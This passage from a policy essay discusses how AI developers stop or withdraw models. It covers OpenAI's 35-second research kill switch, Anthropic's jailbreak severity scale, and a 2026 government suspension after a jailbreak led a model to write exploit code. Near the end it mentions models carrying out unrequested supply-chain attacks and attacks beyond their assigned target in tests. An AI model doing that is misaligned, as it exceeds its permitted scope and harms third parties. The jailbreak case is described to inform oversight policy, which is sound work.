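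OpenAI's answer was Control Room, a central system for stopping research work, which it announced on 9 November. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment, and the job receives an identification number. If the job involves a model acting as an agent, it also needs an approved safety case.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the number is still valid.
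3. To stop the job, a researcher or a monitoring system cancels the number. The model produces nothing more for that job after 35 seconds at most.

The 35-second delay occurs because OpenAI stores recent authorisations to cope with the volume of requests. It wants to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses all requests, which stops the models. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly change their experiment code, and those changes might break a safety mechanism placed there.

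Control Room shortens only the last step. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin when somebody or something has decided to stop the job. Most of the delay in September came before a working stop instruction, and a faster switch would not have helped staff who were unsure whether to press it. Letting the monitoring system cancel jobs by itself does help, but it makes the false alarm rate important. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how many of the stops were mistaken.

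### What developers have published about released models

Both of these rules cover research. For released models, Raj reports only that OpenAI already has systems that can take them down, which are simpler to operate because it serves its products from more centralised infrastructure. These systems make withdrawal possible but don't set a condition that requires it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the release of a High model once its risks are "sufficiently minimized", and the EU code obliges a signatory to act when a risk is no longer acceptable. Under either wording, an employee would still have to judge how many incidents are too many.

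OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework comes closer, since the company records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. These could become rollback conditions if OpenAI gave each one a threshold and a time limit and published them with the system card. OpenAI also has the data to do this, because it now monitors frontier models in most of the settings where it deploys them, including outside the company.

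Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which the company is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do
- how many different kinds of attack it makes possible
- how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
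- how easily other people can find the technique.

For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin "deploying preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. But the proposal does not set a score that defines the most severe class, and preliminary mitigations need not include withdrawal. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, which is far too late for a developer's first required action.

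Neither OpenAI's research rules nor Anthropic's scale sets an incident rate at which a company must withdraw a released model. xAI could use its numerical limits for release to decide when to withdraw one. It could repeat its test of restricted queries every week with newly discovered jailbreaks, and restrict the model whenever the result exceeds the limit.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because the US government ordered it to. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive security work.

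On 12 June, three days after the release, the government forbade Anthropic to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The order came in a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent it, and calls the order unprecedented. The order was based on export controls, which the government was not previously known to have used on a particular frontier model.

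The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found prompts that bypassed Fable's safeguards. Given these prompts, the model identified software flaws and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

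Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It had said at the launch that narrow jailbreaks were inevitable, and it argued that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. The company had an obvious interest in this view, but outsiders can check whether a small model writes the same code. If it does, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new.

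The government could reply that one known jailbreak suggests others, and that three days after a launch nobody can be sure the first one found is the worst. A short suspension for further tests would have been defensible if it had come with a stated question and an end date, but the letter apparently contained neither. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided it acts under a law with a clear and transparent process.

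On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, which MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Mythos has weaker safeguards than Fable, but its users were a known group. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable was publicly available again the next day.

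According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to inform the government of malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models. Anthropic said it would also give government evaluators early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

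It also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. A blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. The classifier flags more harmless coding work than the old one did.

The 99% figure is the only term that can be checked numerically, and it applies to one technique. The other terms don't specify how much misuse would require withdrawing the models again, so another report like Amazon's could start the same dispute. Anthropic writes that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that accurately describes the researchers' opinion, the suspension changed the company's relationship with the government more than it changed the safeguards.

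A published condition would have given Anthropic and the government a shared standard to argue from. Anthropic already distinguished narrow jailbreaks from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour, and nobody had found a universal one for Fable 5. At launch, Anthropic could have announced that it would fix a narrow jailbreak within a set number of days and suspend the affected functions within hours of confirming a universal one. The condition would not have bound the government, but officials would have had to explain why it was too weak or why Amazon's report met it.

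### What withdrawal cannot undo

Withdrawal affects only the developer's own servers, so it cannot stop people from running stolen or openly released weights. Sam Altman gave this reason for more safety tests when he postponed OpenAI's open model in July 2025, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*.

A developer also cannot take back answers that users already have, such as instructions for making a pathogen or code for attacking a bank. Programs that a model has written and started may keep running without it. In OpenAI's Control Room, for example, a research process can continue after it loses access to the model.

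For harms of this kind, the condition has to depend on an earlier signal, because a count of incidents comes too late. A developer could suspend the relevant functions when its own paid testers find a universal jailbreak, when it sees signs that somebody is copying the weights, or when a new study finds that the model is above a capability threshold the developer had assumed it was below at release. These signals will produce more false alarms per real disaster than incident counts would, which is acceptable if the developer restricts only the dangerous function.

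Good records make it easier to limit the damage that remains after a model is withdrawn. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, although it says this policy puts it at a real disadvantage with customers. Such records could show which accounts used a technique and what the model gave them, so that the company can warn the victims. If the misuse began more than 30 days earlier, the records would cover only part of it.

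### What withdrawal costs users

Withdrawing a model disrupts people who depend on it and have done nothing wrong. When Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, companies that had built it into their software faced interruptions even if all their staff were American. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to search their internal tools and customer systems for connections to either model and disable or redirect them. They also had to check what their systems did when the model did not respond, since some software switches automatically to the newest model. A hospital or a security team may not be able to do all this in one evening.

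These costs are a reason to prepare for withdrawal, and a developer that has prepared can act on weaker evidence. The most useful preparation is to have an older model that can take over. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout the suspension, so many customers could move to Opus 4.8. A developer that wants this option has to keep the older model running, with enough spare computing capacity for a sudden increase in traffic, and test it regularly with the tools that customers use now. Customers should know beforehand which model they will get.

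The older model also has to be safer in the respect that led to the withdrawal, which age alone does not guarantee. GPT-5.6 Sol would be the natural replacement for GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI withdrew Astra because of unrequested supply-chain attacks, Sol would be a reasonable choice, because it carried out far fewer in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation. But if the problem were attacks on systems close to the assigned target, switching to Sol could increase them, because Sol did much worse than Astra in OpenAI's honeypot test. In that case, OpenAI would do better to keep Astra running with its unsupervised tasks switched off.
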